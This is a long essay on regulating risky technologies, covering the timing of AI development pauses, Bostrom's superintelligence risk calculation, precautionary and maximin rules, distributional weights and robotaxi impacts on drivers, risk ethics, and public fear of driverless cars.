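Whether a pause is long enough depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan examines a regulator who wants to keep the risk below about 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, researchers would have to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, which means halving it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, so the work needs at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, because development at full speed would take 18 and the delay can add 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot meet both goals.

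### Whose lives count, and who agreed?

Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are already alive. This restriction is surprising because his earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the far future, and Häggström objects to it in *Full speed ahead!*. Including future people can lower the acceptable risk from 97% to about 0.14%, assuming that humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for a million years, that every year of life counts equally, and that superintelligence would affect later generations only by preventing them from existing.

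That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since later generations could live longer too. Jones shows that concern for the future can even raise the acceptable risk. If AI doubled lifespans and births stayed the same, the population would double, and someone who cared only about the total amount of life would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. But few people care only about that total, and many would rather be confident that humanity will survive than gamble on doubling its size.

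Because Bostrom's inequality leaves out future generations, it would permit killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, just as it permits a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would reject the first deal, even though it guarantees survivors. The inequality shows only when a risk raises life expectancy, which is not enough to make the risk acceptable.

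Häggström also argues that most people would refuse even a small chance of being killed by AI in return for a very long life, and that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. The surgery analogy supports this, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is clearly worth the risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences beyond their own lifespan, but replied that concern for their children favours waiting while concern for their parents favours moving quickly. He defended the focus on existing people as one part of a more complex moral view. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't address consent. A patient who refuses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence would risk the lives of billions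 of people who never agreed.

### Rules that need no probability

A regulator who can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe may look for a rule that doesn't require an estimate. The best known is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit. Under this form, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

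The weak form works well when a precaution is cheap. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of the pandemic in the first example. Even at one in a million, it would prevent $71 million of expected loss. It is therefore worth buying at every probability in that table, including those at which the system itself should not go ahead, and the regulator doesn't need to know which probability is right. But if the safeguard cost $5 billion, the weak form wouldn't settle whether to buy it, because it would be worth the money at one in 10,000 but not at one in a million.

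The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rules out every option, because inaction has dangers too. It would forbid releasing driverless cars, since they might kill people, and also forbid holding them back, since human drivers will certainly kill people. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. It does give a usable answer when nearly all the danger is on one side, for example when a company wants to replace a safe product with a risky one that does the same job.

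Maximin is a more precise rule, under which the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the pandemic example, the worst outcome of releasing the system is 10 million deaths and the worst outcome of refusing it is the loss of $2 billion, so the regulator would refuse it. The decision would be the same even if the chance of a pandemic were one in a trillion, when the expected loss would be just $142. No society could live by this rule, since almost anything might conceivably lead to disaster.

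In a later article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule a terrible guide to regulation in general but defends it for some catastrophes. The case for it is strongest when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is truly disastrous, and avoiding that outcome doesn't impose very high costs or sacrifice very large gains. Jones's models help show when the last condition holds. Comfortable people give up little by refusing AI if it would mainly make them richer and utility has a ceiling, but they give up a great deal if it would double their lifespans, which makes maximin much harder to defend. The rule also can't settle the choice when both options could end in extinction, as when superintelligence could kill everyone but might also prevent a war or pandemic that otherwise would.

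The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite presumption in 2004. His proactionary principle treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. They must count the benefits a restriction would prevent as well as the harm. This is a sensible starting point when failures are small, visible and fixable. If one of 500 driverless taxis hits a parked van, the company can pay for the damage and correct the software.

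A presumption in favour of trying things is much less convincing when the first serious failure could kill most of the people who would have learned from it. More's principle partly allows for this, since under it protective measures should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. But to apply it to a catastrophe, a regulator still has to estimate the probability.

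## Who gets the benefits and who bears the risk?

A company that runs driverless taxis exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, as a company that launched superintelligence would, though the risk from taxis is far smaller. The taxis also put some people out of work. The city found that its taxi fleet had a net benefit of $48.2 million compared with average drivers, but that figure shows neither the lack of consent nor the lost work.

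The same figures look different when an analyst sorts them by the group affected. Riders choose to accept the taxis' risks, but bystanders, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, share the streets with the taxis without having chosen to. Cab drivers lose work. Suppose riders and bystanders each get half of the safety benefit, and everyone stuck behind a stalled taxi is a bystander.

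| Group | Gains ($ million over ten years) | Losses ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | Safety 49.9, time 38.3, new trips 21.1 | None | +109.3 |
| Bystanders | Safety 49.9 | Blocked streets 53.6 | −3.7 |
| Cab drivers | None | Lost pay 57.5 | −57.5 |

Riders gain from the fleet, while bystanders and drivers lose. The fleet still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the riders gain more than the other two groups lose, but nothing requires the riders to compensate them. Each bystander loses very little, and many bystanders also ride, but each driver loses $28,740.

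### When a dollar counts for more

An extra $100 matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner. Distributional weights build this into the sum by multiplying each person's gains and losses by

weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^ε

where ε measures how quickly money loses value as people get richer. At ε = 0 everyone's dollar counts the same. The Office of Management and Budget's revised *Circular A-4* (2023) used the US median income as the reference and 1.4 as the power.

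Suppose a project gives $100 to someone with twice the median income and costs someone with half the median income $60. The unweighted net benefit is $40. If dollars are weighted by income, each of the richer person's dollars counts for 0.38 and each of the poorer person's for 2.64, so the net benefit becomes 38 − 158, or about −120.

Most of the city's ledger needs no weights. A rich person would usually pay more than a poor one for the same cut in risk, so using one value of a statistical life for everybody already gives the poor person's safety extra weight. Under the circular, agencies were therefore not to weight that value again. Much the same applies to valuing everyone's time at a flat $21.80 an hour. The exception is the drivers' lost pay, which is actual money. The table uses an assumed driver's income of two-thirds of the median.

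| Power (ε) | $100 gain and $60 loss | City's fleet ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +40 | +48.2 |
| 1.0 | −70 | +19.4 |
| 1.4 | −120 | +4.2 |
| 1.5 | −134 | about 0 |

With a power of 1.4, the fleet passes only if drivers earn more than about 65% of the median. The result also depends on the power, and economists disagree about its value. The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 to calculate its discount rate but cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

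### What governments do now

The 2023 circular allowed agencies to use weights but did not require it, and an agency that used them also had to show the unweighted total. The revision took effect for proposed rules on 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so agencies had less than a year to try it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weights. Its author helped produce the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, while working at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024.

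President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision on 31 January 2025, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). In April the office's director revoked the revised companion circular on federal spending and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). US agencies are back to giving each dollar equal weight, whoever gains or loses it. Under the reinstated 2003 circular, they are supposed to describe separately who gains and who loses, but they rarely do, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost benefit analysis guidelines*.

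Britain has kept the idea. HM Treasury's manual for judging public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), requires officials who analyse distribution to show which groups gain or lose from transfers of money, even though transfers cancel out in the total. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages the use of distributional weights where they are relevant. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published research on its method for applying these weights to transport projects. The research also covered how benefits pass into other markets (Department for Transport, 2026, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*). For example, a better bus service may benefit landlords if rents rise along the route.

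### Should taxes do this job instead?

The main argument against weights is that governments can usually help poorer people more cheaply by giving them money. In the $100 and $60 example, a regulator who uses weights blocks the project, which saves the poorer person $60 but denies the richer person a $100 gain. The government could instead allow the project, tax the winner and pay the loser $60. Taxing the winner wastes some money, because people work less or put effort into avoiding taxes. But as long as moving the $60 wastes less than $40, the richer person still gains and the poorer person is no worse off.

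Large weights can also justify very wasteful policies. At a power of 1.4, a dollar to someone on a tenth of the median income counts as much as $25 to someone on the median. A rule that took $24 from people on the median to give that person $1 would therefore pass, even though sending them the money directly would do far more good.

Most of the experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government thought its changes on distribution were ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). *Why OMB's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the weights turn an efficiency test into a tool for redistribution and assume that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income. The economist Hammitt (2026) points out in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among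 Individuals* that nobody has an objective way to compare people's wellbeing, so someone has to choose the weights by judgement.

Counting a cleaner's dollar the same as a surgeon's is also a judgement, and probably a worse one. The argument from taxes is stronger, but it works only if the government actually compensates the people who lose out, and the income tax doesn't distinguish between a cab driver who lost work to robotaxis and one who retired. A city would do well to calculate the total with both equal and unequal weights, and to treat a large gap between the two results as a reason to arrange compensation before it considers refusing the fleet.

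### What is happening to drivers

The evidence on drivers is still thin, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. The best evidence is from Los Angeles, where ride-hail drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Tidmarsh (2026) reports this in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, citing an analysis by Gridwise, whose app drivers use to track their earnings. Waymo may not have caused the drop, since demand for rides may have fallen for other reasons. A stronger test would compare drivers inside Waymo's service area with drivers just outside it, before and after Waymo arrived.

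Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta also blames Waymo for lower pay. This is plausible because Waymo's cars there get passengers through Uber's app.

Falling pay differs from the loss in the city's ledger, where 2,000 drivers are each assumed to go six months without work. Most ride-hail drivers are self-employed, so instead of being dismissed, they wait longer between fares and take home less. If 20,000 drivers each lost $2,874, the total would be the same $57.5 million. Each driver would find the loss easier to bear, but it would hardly show up in the unemployment figures, so a government would find it harder to detect and repay.

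Robotaxis shift some of the work from driving to cleaning, charging, repairing and remotely assisting the cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research on this shift. Former Lyft drivers already clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore's *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026). Such jobs may be steadier than driving, but depot jobs have fixed shifts, and many people drive because they can choose their hours.

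Delegates at the GMB union's conference in Britain heard in June 2026 that robotaxis put more than 300,000 private-hire jobs at risk (Morning Star, 2026, *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer*). That figure looks more like a count of the people who do this work than a forecast of job losses. London has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, and The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) argues that immigrants, for whom taxi driving has been a way into work, will lose most. The world had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Salvador cites. If all of them operated in London and each did the work of three drivers, they would replace a fifth of the city's drivers.

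Speed could matter as much as the final number. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models an economy in which automation spreads along an S-shaped curve and displaced workers queue for retraining. The flow of workers into the queue peaks at

total jobs lost × speed of adoption ÷ 4

Among the city's 2,000 drivers, job losses peak at 200 a year if the adoption speed is 0.4 a year, and at 1,000 a year if it is 2. If the city can retrain 300 drivers a year, the queue for retraining stays short in the first case and grows quickly in the second. Workers who face a long wait followed by poor pay leave the workforce for good. Companies adopt the technology faster than is best for society because they ignore the queue they create.

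This result is theoretical, uses no data on drivers, and leaves out benefits such as lives saved. In the city, a year's delay would forgo $14.2 million in safety benefits, or about $7,100 per driver. Spending that sum on retraining seems much better than holding back the fleet. Levy Yeyati's model supports this, because the best speed of adoption in it rises when more retraining is available.

### Where the cars go

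The 8,000 robotaxis operated in roughly 20 cities, so most people who can't drive gained nothing from them. Companies start where riders are plentiful and the weather is good. About 40% of American road deaths happen in rural areas, where robotaxis hardly operate and a fleet would struggle to pay for itself.

Even inside a service area, the benefits don't reach everyone. New trips by people who cannot drive count as a benefit, but someone who can't leave their wheelchair can't use an ordinary car, even a self-driving one. A city could require accessible vehicles and service to poorer districts as conditions of the permit. The company would probably cover the cost by raising fares for riders elsewhere.

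### Six deaths instead of twelve

Some people can also be worse off even when total deaths fall. Over ten years the city's fleet would cause six deaths where average drivers would cause twelve. If none of the six people would have been among the twelve, the fleet would save twelve lives but kill six people who would otherwise have lived.

Philosophers disagree about whether the six have been wronged. Those who take the ex ante view judge the policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. If a million residents share the risk equally, the fleet cuts each one's yearly chance of death from 1.2 in a million to 0.6 in a million, so everybody had reason to agree. Those who take the ex post view judge the policy by how people's lives turn out, and six of them turn out very badly because the city approved the fleet.

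Frick (2015) defends a form of the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Contractualists hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person separately, so small gains to many people can't simply add up to outweigh one person's large loss. Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children die. Frick thinks the second vaccine is permissible because it gives every child a better prospect. But if doctors knew beforehand which 1,000 children it would fail, they could not justify it to those children.

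A simple ex post view rejects the second vaccine in both cases, because a death is worse than a limp. It would also forbid many ordinary activities, such as pizza deliveries and robotaxi trips. A robotaxi trip worth $10 to the rider might, very rarely, kill a pedestrian, and no single rider's $10 outweighs a death. The ex post view is less troublesome when robotaxis replace human drivers, because someone dies under either policy. The strongest complaint on each side is then a lost life, and it seems reasonable to choose the policy with fewer deaths.

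The ex ante view is more demanding than it first appears, because a lower total doesn't mean that everyone's risk fell. Suppose 50,000 of the million residents cycle. Human drivers would kill 0.2 cyclists a year and the fleet would kill 0.3, while deaths among everyone else would fall from 1.0 to 0.3. The fleet still halves deaths. But each cyclist's risk rises by 2 in a million, while each other resident's falls by about 0.7 in a million. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the view as satisfying the strongest individual claim, and here that claim belongs to the cyclists, so the fleet fails. (Waymo's own record is much better for cyclists than this invented one.)

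Critics find this dependence on information strange. In Frick's two cases the same number of children die, and only the doctors' knowledge differs. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the ex ante view gives moral importance to irrelevant facts about who the victims are, and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. For regulators, the practical danger is that companies can benefit from not investigating risks. A company that never checks whether its cars fail to detect wheelchair users can keep claiming that everybody's risk fell. Regulators can prevent this by judging the fleet on the risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

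In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from everyone's right not to have others impose risks on them. Nobody could move if that right were absolute. He therefore argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all get to travel. A pedestrian who never takes a robotaxi can still gain if the taxis replace more dangerous drivers. The children in the earlier example probably can't gain, because their risk beside a school bus rose fivefold.

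Hansson's test is attractive because it covers the whole exchange and requires more than a small net gain for each person. Its weakness is the word "equitable", which leaves most of the dispute unresolved. Cab drivers are an easier case. At the federal value, the cut in each driver's risk of death is worth $8.22 a year, while each driver loses $28,740. This exchange fails Hansson's test, and it also fails Frick's because everyone can see beforehand who will lose.

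### How a car divides risk

Driving software can shift risk from one person to another, for example by choosing how much room to leave a cyclist. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested this in 683 simulated traffic scenes of turning, merging and motorway driving. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculated it separately for the automated car and for each other road user. These risks can differ because a lorry driver may not see a car in the blind spot, and a collision between a cyclist and a driver harms the cyclist far more.

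The researchers then had the car minimise its own risk, other road users' risk, or the average of the two. When it minimised the average, its own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than when it minimised only its own, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when minimising its own risk, but waited when minimising the average. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because the car took on so much risk itself.

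These percentages come from a model, so they don't translate directly into injuries. In the model, other vehicles didn't react to the automated car, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict its movements. But the trade looks fair in principle, since only the passenger benefits from the trip. Germany's ethics commission similarly ruled that those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. An empty robotaxi has no passengers to protect, so it should accept much more risk to itself than an occupied one.

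A company may not choose this balance on its own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. A regulator could remove the competitive pressure to favor passengers by setting the same rule for every company.

### Does the car see everyone equally well?

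Even careful planning software can't protect a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern labelled pedestrians in American street images by skin tone and found that standard detection programs did about five percentage points worse, on average, for people with darker skin. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors and found a gap of 7.5 points by skin tone and nearly 20 between adults and children. A later version of the paper emphasises age.

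Both teams tested research software on single camera images. Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures shape and distance with laser pulses, so the results for skin tone may not carry over. The result for children is more worrying, because a child is a smaller target for any sensor. A short delay matters because a car at 25 mph travels 18 feet in half a second.

Crash records can't yet show whether self-driving cars put children at greater risk than adults. Waymo's longer record includes only seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. If one pedestrian in ten is a child and children faced three times the usual risk, about two of the injured would be children, which could easily happen by chance. Track tests with dummies of different sizes and clothing, in daylight and at night, would give an answer much sooner. If the car detected children later than adults, the regulator could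 require it to drive more slowly near schools until the company fixed the problem.

### Paying the people who lose

With compensation, the winners actually pay the losers instead of just being able to. Compensating the city's drivers would be affordable, since a levy of 41 cents a trip for ten years would cover the whole $57.5 million, with interest at 7%. New South Wales did something similar after Uber arrived. Since 2018 it has charged roughly one Australian dollar a trip on taxis and ride-hailing to fund payments to the industry. Much of that money went to owners of taxi licences, and drivers who rented their cabs had no asset for the state to buy out. A city that wants to help drivers would have to base payments on their past earnings, which the ride-hail apps already record.

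Bystanders need a different arrangement. Each blockage in the ledger wastes about $436 of other people's time, so the city could charge the company that amount and spend the money on its streets. The charge would also give the company a reason to prevent blockages. If fares rose to cover both the levy and the charge, riders would be about $2 million worse off over the decade, because bystanders would receive the payments and keep their half of the safety benefit. The city could avoid that by paying part of the drivers' compensation from general taxes, since the whole city gets safer streets.

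Robotaxis could make compensation for injuries easier to collect. California requires ordinary drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for one person's injuries, and some drivers carry none. It requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million. But a robotaxi's victim may have to prove that there was a defect in millions of lines of code, which is harder than proving that a human driver was careless. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this problem by making the insurer pay the victim when a self-driving car causes an accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

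Some victims would still get nothing. A patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late because of a stalled taxi may never prove that the delay made the illness worse. A no-fault fund could pay for harm without a finding of blame. The United States has such a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In the city, a fund that paid the ledger's full values for every death and injury the fleet caused would cost about 71 cents a trip.

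*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims deserve compensation. If the policy was justified to everyone beforehand, the person who is later hit seems to have no complaint. A supporter could answer that adding compensation to a policy improves everyone's prospects, so people could reasonably reject the same policy without it. That answer is weakest for the six people who die, because only their families can receive the money.

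## Should public fear of machine failures count?

Even if a fund paid every victim in full, many people would still be afraid of driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). The city's ledger has no row for this fear. Some of it probably comes from mistaken beliefs about how often the cars crash, but some may be an objection that would remain even if everyone knew the crash record.

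### What people find frightening

Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit, but that figure is unreliable because the curves it came from are unreliable. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, having them rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as how new the risk is and whether people take it on voluntarily. Two underlying qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the ratings. Dread is strongest for risks that seem catastrophic and certain to kill.

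In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 83 Americans and got almost the same ranking of risks. People still rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, although cars kill far more people. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and it now depended more on whether a risk was involuntary and beyond people's control. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with robotaxis and can't control them, so this research suggests that robotaxis will frighten people more than their death toll alone would.

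Greater dread doesn't always lead people to demand greater safety improvements, though. Participants in the repeat study wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer, but nuclear power only about two and a half times safer.

### How many times safer?

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Some judged human-driven cars and the rest judged self-driving ones. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and rated them from "never accept" to "fully accept". Fewer people accepted the higher risks, and the pattern was regular enough for the researchers to calculate what risk half of them would accept. For human drivers it was one death a year per 480,000 people, and for self-driving cars one per 2 million. Over the whole range of answers, people wanted self-driving cars to be four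 to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found a similar ratio among 549 people in South Korea. The ratio there averaged 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China.

Turning these answers into a legal limit would be a mistake. China's actual road death rate was about one in 5,300, roughly 90 times what half the respondents said they would accept from human drivers, so by that standard China would have to ban ordinary cars. The ratio between the accepted risks for the two kinds of car is more informative, because whatever makes people understate the risk they tolerate probably affects both answers.

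Waymo already meets the ratio for injuries. In the insurers' study, its cars had about a fifth of the human rate of non-fatal injury crashes. Most Americans still don't want to ride in a driverless car, perhaps because many don't know the record or don't believe it. In a second experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi driver or a self-driving car with exactly average safety. The students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear or dread did.

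Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, tested another explanation, that people compare the car with themselves. In a survey of 1,745 Americans, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Most people can be safer than the average driver, because a few terrible drivers can pull the average down. But in a second survey of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans, and only half of drivers can be better than the median. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

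Some of that demand is reasonable. In the invented city, sober drivers would cause 0.8 deaths compared with 1.2 for average drivers, so a sober driver gains safety only from a car that is more than a third safer than average. That gives the sober driver a reason to decline a ride, but a council isn't deciding who must ride. People outside the car are safer if it replaces a driver who is less safe than the car, however well those people drive themselves.

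Overconfidence may not explain how much safety people demand from self-driving cars. In a third study, Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and asked for less safety from a human driver, but their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change.

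### Does a ride change people's minds?

Only 5% of the adults in Pew's survey had ridden in a driverless car. Of those, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. Riding might not have made them more comfortable, since the same gap would appear if people who were already comfortable were much more likely to take a ride.

J.D. Power's 2024 study, an older survey, gives slightly better evidence. According to ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis*, confidence was 76% among people who had ridden in a robotaxi, 34% among people who lived in a robotaxi city but had never ridden in one, and 20% in the general population. The middle group hadn't chosen to ride, so its higher confidence than the general population's may have come from seeing the cars every day, although people in these cities may have been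 keener on robotaxis from the start. A company could settle the question cheaply by giving free rides to people picked at random and surveying them before and after.

National opinion has hardly moved while Waymo has expanded. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Tarantas News, 2026) reports that J.D. Power's confidence index stood at 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as two years earlier, even though more people could now correctly say what full automation means. In the underlying survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, people were most comfortable with the idea of having goods delivered by self-driving vehicles, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with a driverless semi-truck (J.D. Power, 2026). The question about sharing the road is more relevant to a council, because people who refuse to ride in driverless vehicles still have to travel alongside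 them.

### Sunstein against Slovic and Kahan

In the late 1980s the US environmental regulator compared the public's worries with its own experts'. The public put radioactive waste and nuclear accidents near the top, but the experts did not rank either. They worried about radon gas in homes, which the public put near the bottom. In *The Laws of Fear*, an essay on Slovic's research, Sunstein (2001) blames such gaps largely on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes. Sunstein concludes that policy should usually follow actual rather than perceived risk.

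Slovic thinks experts have a cruder view of risk than the public. Experts mostly count deaths, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is involuntary, uncontrollable, unfairly shared or likely to fall on future generations. Slovic calls this a "rival rationality" that deserves respect.

Sunstein's best reply is that the experimenters supplied the scales, so participants didn't mention these qualities unprompted. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th. Both are voluntary, so it is hard to see which quality could explain the gap, but a belief that tobacco kills far more people easily could. People may rate a hazard high on dread simply because they think it kills a lot of people.

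The legal scholar Dan Kahan sided with Slovic and made a broader argument. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, hold that cultural outlooks shape how people, including experts, judge risks, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss public perceptions as errors of reasoning. Even so, Braman and colleagues, including Kahan and Slovic, suggest in their review *Fear of Democracy* that expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from a divisive fight over whose vision of society it endorses. This may be the best defence of Sunstein's programme.

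Sunstein seems right about mistakes of fact. If residents mistakenly believe that Waymo's cars injure more people than human drivers do, a council that acted on that belief would cause more injuries. But a resident who objects that a company is using public streets without asking anyone has made no factual mistake, and a better crash record doesn't address the objection. One person can hold both views, and a survey that measures only comfort can't separate them. A council therefore needs to know what the fear is meant to be evidence of before it can decide how much weight to give it.

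### Counting fear as a harm

Fear is unpleasant whether or not it is justified, and it can lead a parent to stop letting a child walk to school or an old man to give up his evening walk. In principle, an analyst can price fear like any other harm, by asking what people would pay to be rid of it.

The total could be large. If the city has a million residents, its fleet's net benefit of $48.2 million is about $48 per resident. If the average resident would pay a one-time sum of $48 to be free of the worry for ten years, the fleet would only break even.

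Such a figure would be easy to inflate. Only fear beyond what human drivers already cause should count, and some residents will be relieved to meet fewer drunk drivers. Discomfort about riding shouldn't count at all, because nobody has to ride. The fear may also fade within a year or two, in which case it shouldn't be counted for ten. If the fear is mistaken, publishing the crash record or holding an open day would probably cost much less than giving up the fleet. Fear should count as a harm, but usually as a modest one that the city should try to reduce.

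### Counting fear as a sign of something missing

Public fear might also be evidence that a cost-benefit analysis values some deaths wrongly. If people reasonably object more to deaths caused by machines than to other deaths, an analyst could give those deaths more weight. US regulators have tried something like this. Sunstein notes that an official analysis of arsenic in drinking water included a test that raised the value of avoiding the risk by 7%, because people had not chosen the risk and could not control it.

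The table applies different weights to the deaths and injuries that the city's fleet would cause, and a constant weight of 1 to those that human drivers would cause.

| Weight on harm from the fleet | Where the weight comes from | City's net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal value for every victim | +48.2 |
| 1.07 | The arsenic analysis | +41.2 |
| 1.48 | The break-even point | about 0 |
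| 4 | The lower end of the Chinese survey | −251 |

A weight of 1.07 hardly matters, but with a weight of 4, a council that looked only at deaths would reject a fleet that prevented 70% of them. It would have to tell the families of the people who died that being killed by a human driver was more acceptable.

People seem to hold preferences of this kind. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment on betrayal aversion, a special dislike of being harmed by something that was meant to protect you. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, that choice means 100 more failures to avoid one injury from the vaccine. The preference may express a real value, but few people would defend it after seeing these numbers.

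A city does better to address objections about control, consent and responsibility directly. If residents fear that nobody will be held responsible for a crash, the city can require insurance that pays without proof of a defect. If they dislike having no control, it can give the police and fire service a way to move a stalled car. These measures address the objections without giving up the lives that autonomous cars save. Giving machine-caused deaths more weight would sacrifice those lives and leave the objections unresolved.

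### Counting fear as a forecast

Even mistaken fear may matter in practice, because frightened voters could shut the industry down. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor can have large effects on society and the economy. In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) list overreaction to accidents among the main obstacles. Kalra's warning about a backlash also assumes that fear can have such effects, and two crashes have tested that assumption.

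On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its safety drivers.

Uber stopped all testing after the crash, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The share of Americans who told the motoring association AAA that they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. But Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, after nine months, and in 2019 investors put $1 billion into the programme. Uber sold it to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020, when the pandemic had cut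 its income and it was trying to stop losing money. Uber lost a good deal of trust after the crash, but expense seems to have been the main reason it gave up the programme.

The rest of the industry carried on. Waymo began charging passengers in Tempe and other Phoenix suburbs in December 2018, less than nine months after Herzberg's death. A federal bill to allow many more cars without standard controls failed in the Senate that month, but several senators had objected to it before the crash. By 2025, according to InsideEVs, 61% of people were afraid, slightly fewer than before the crash.

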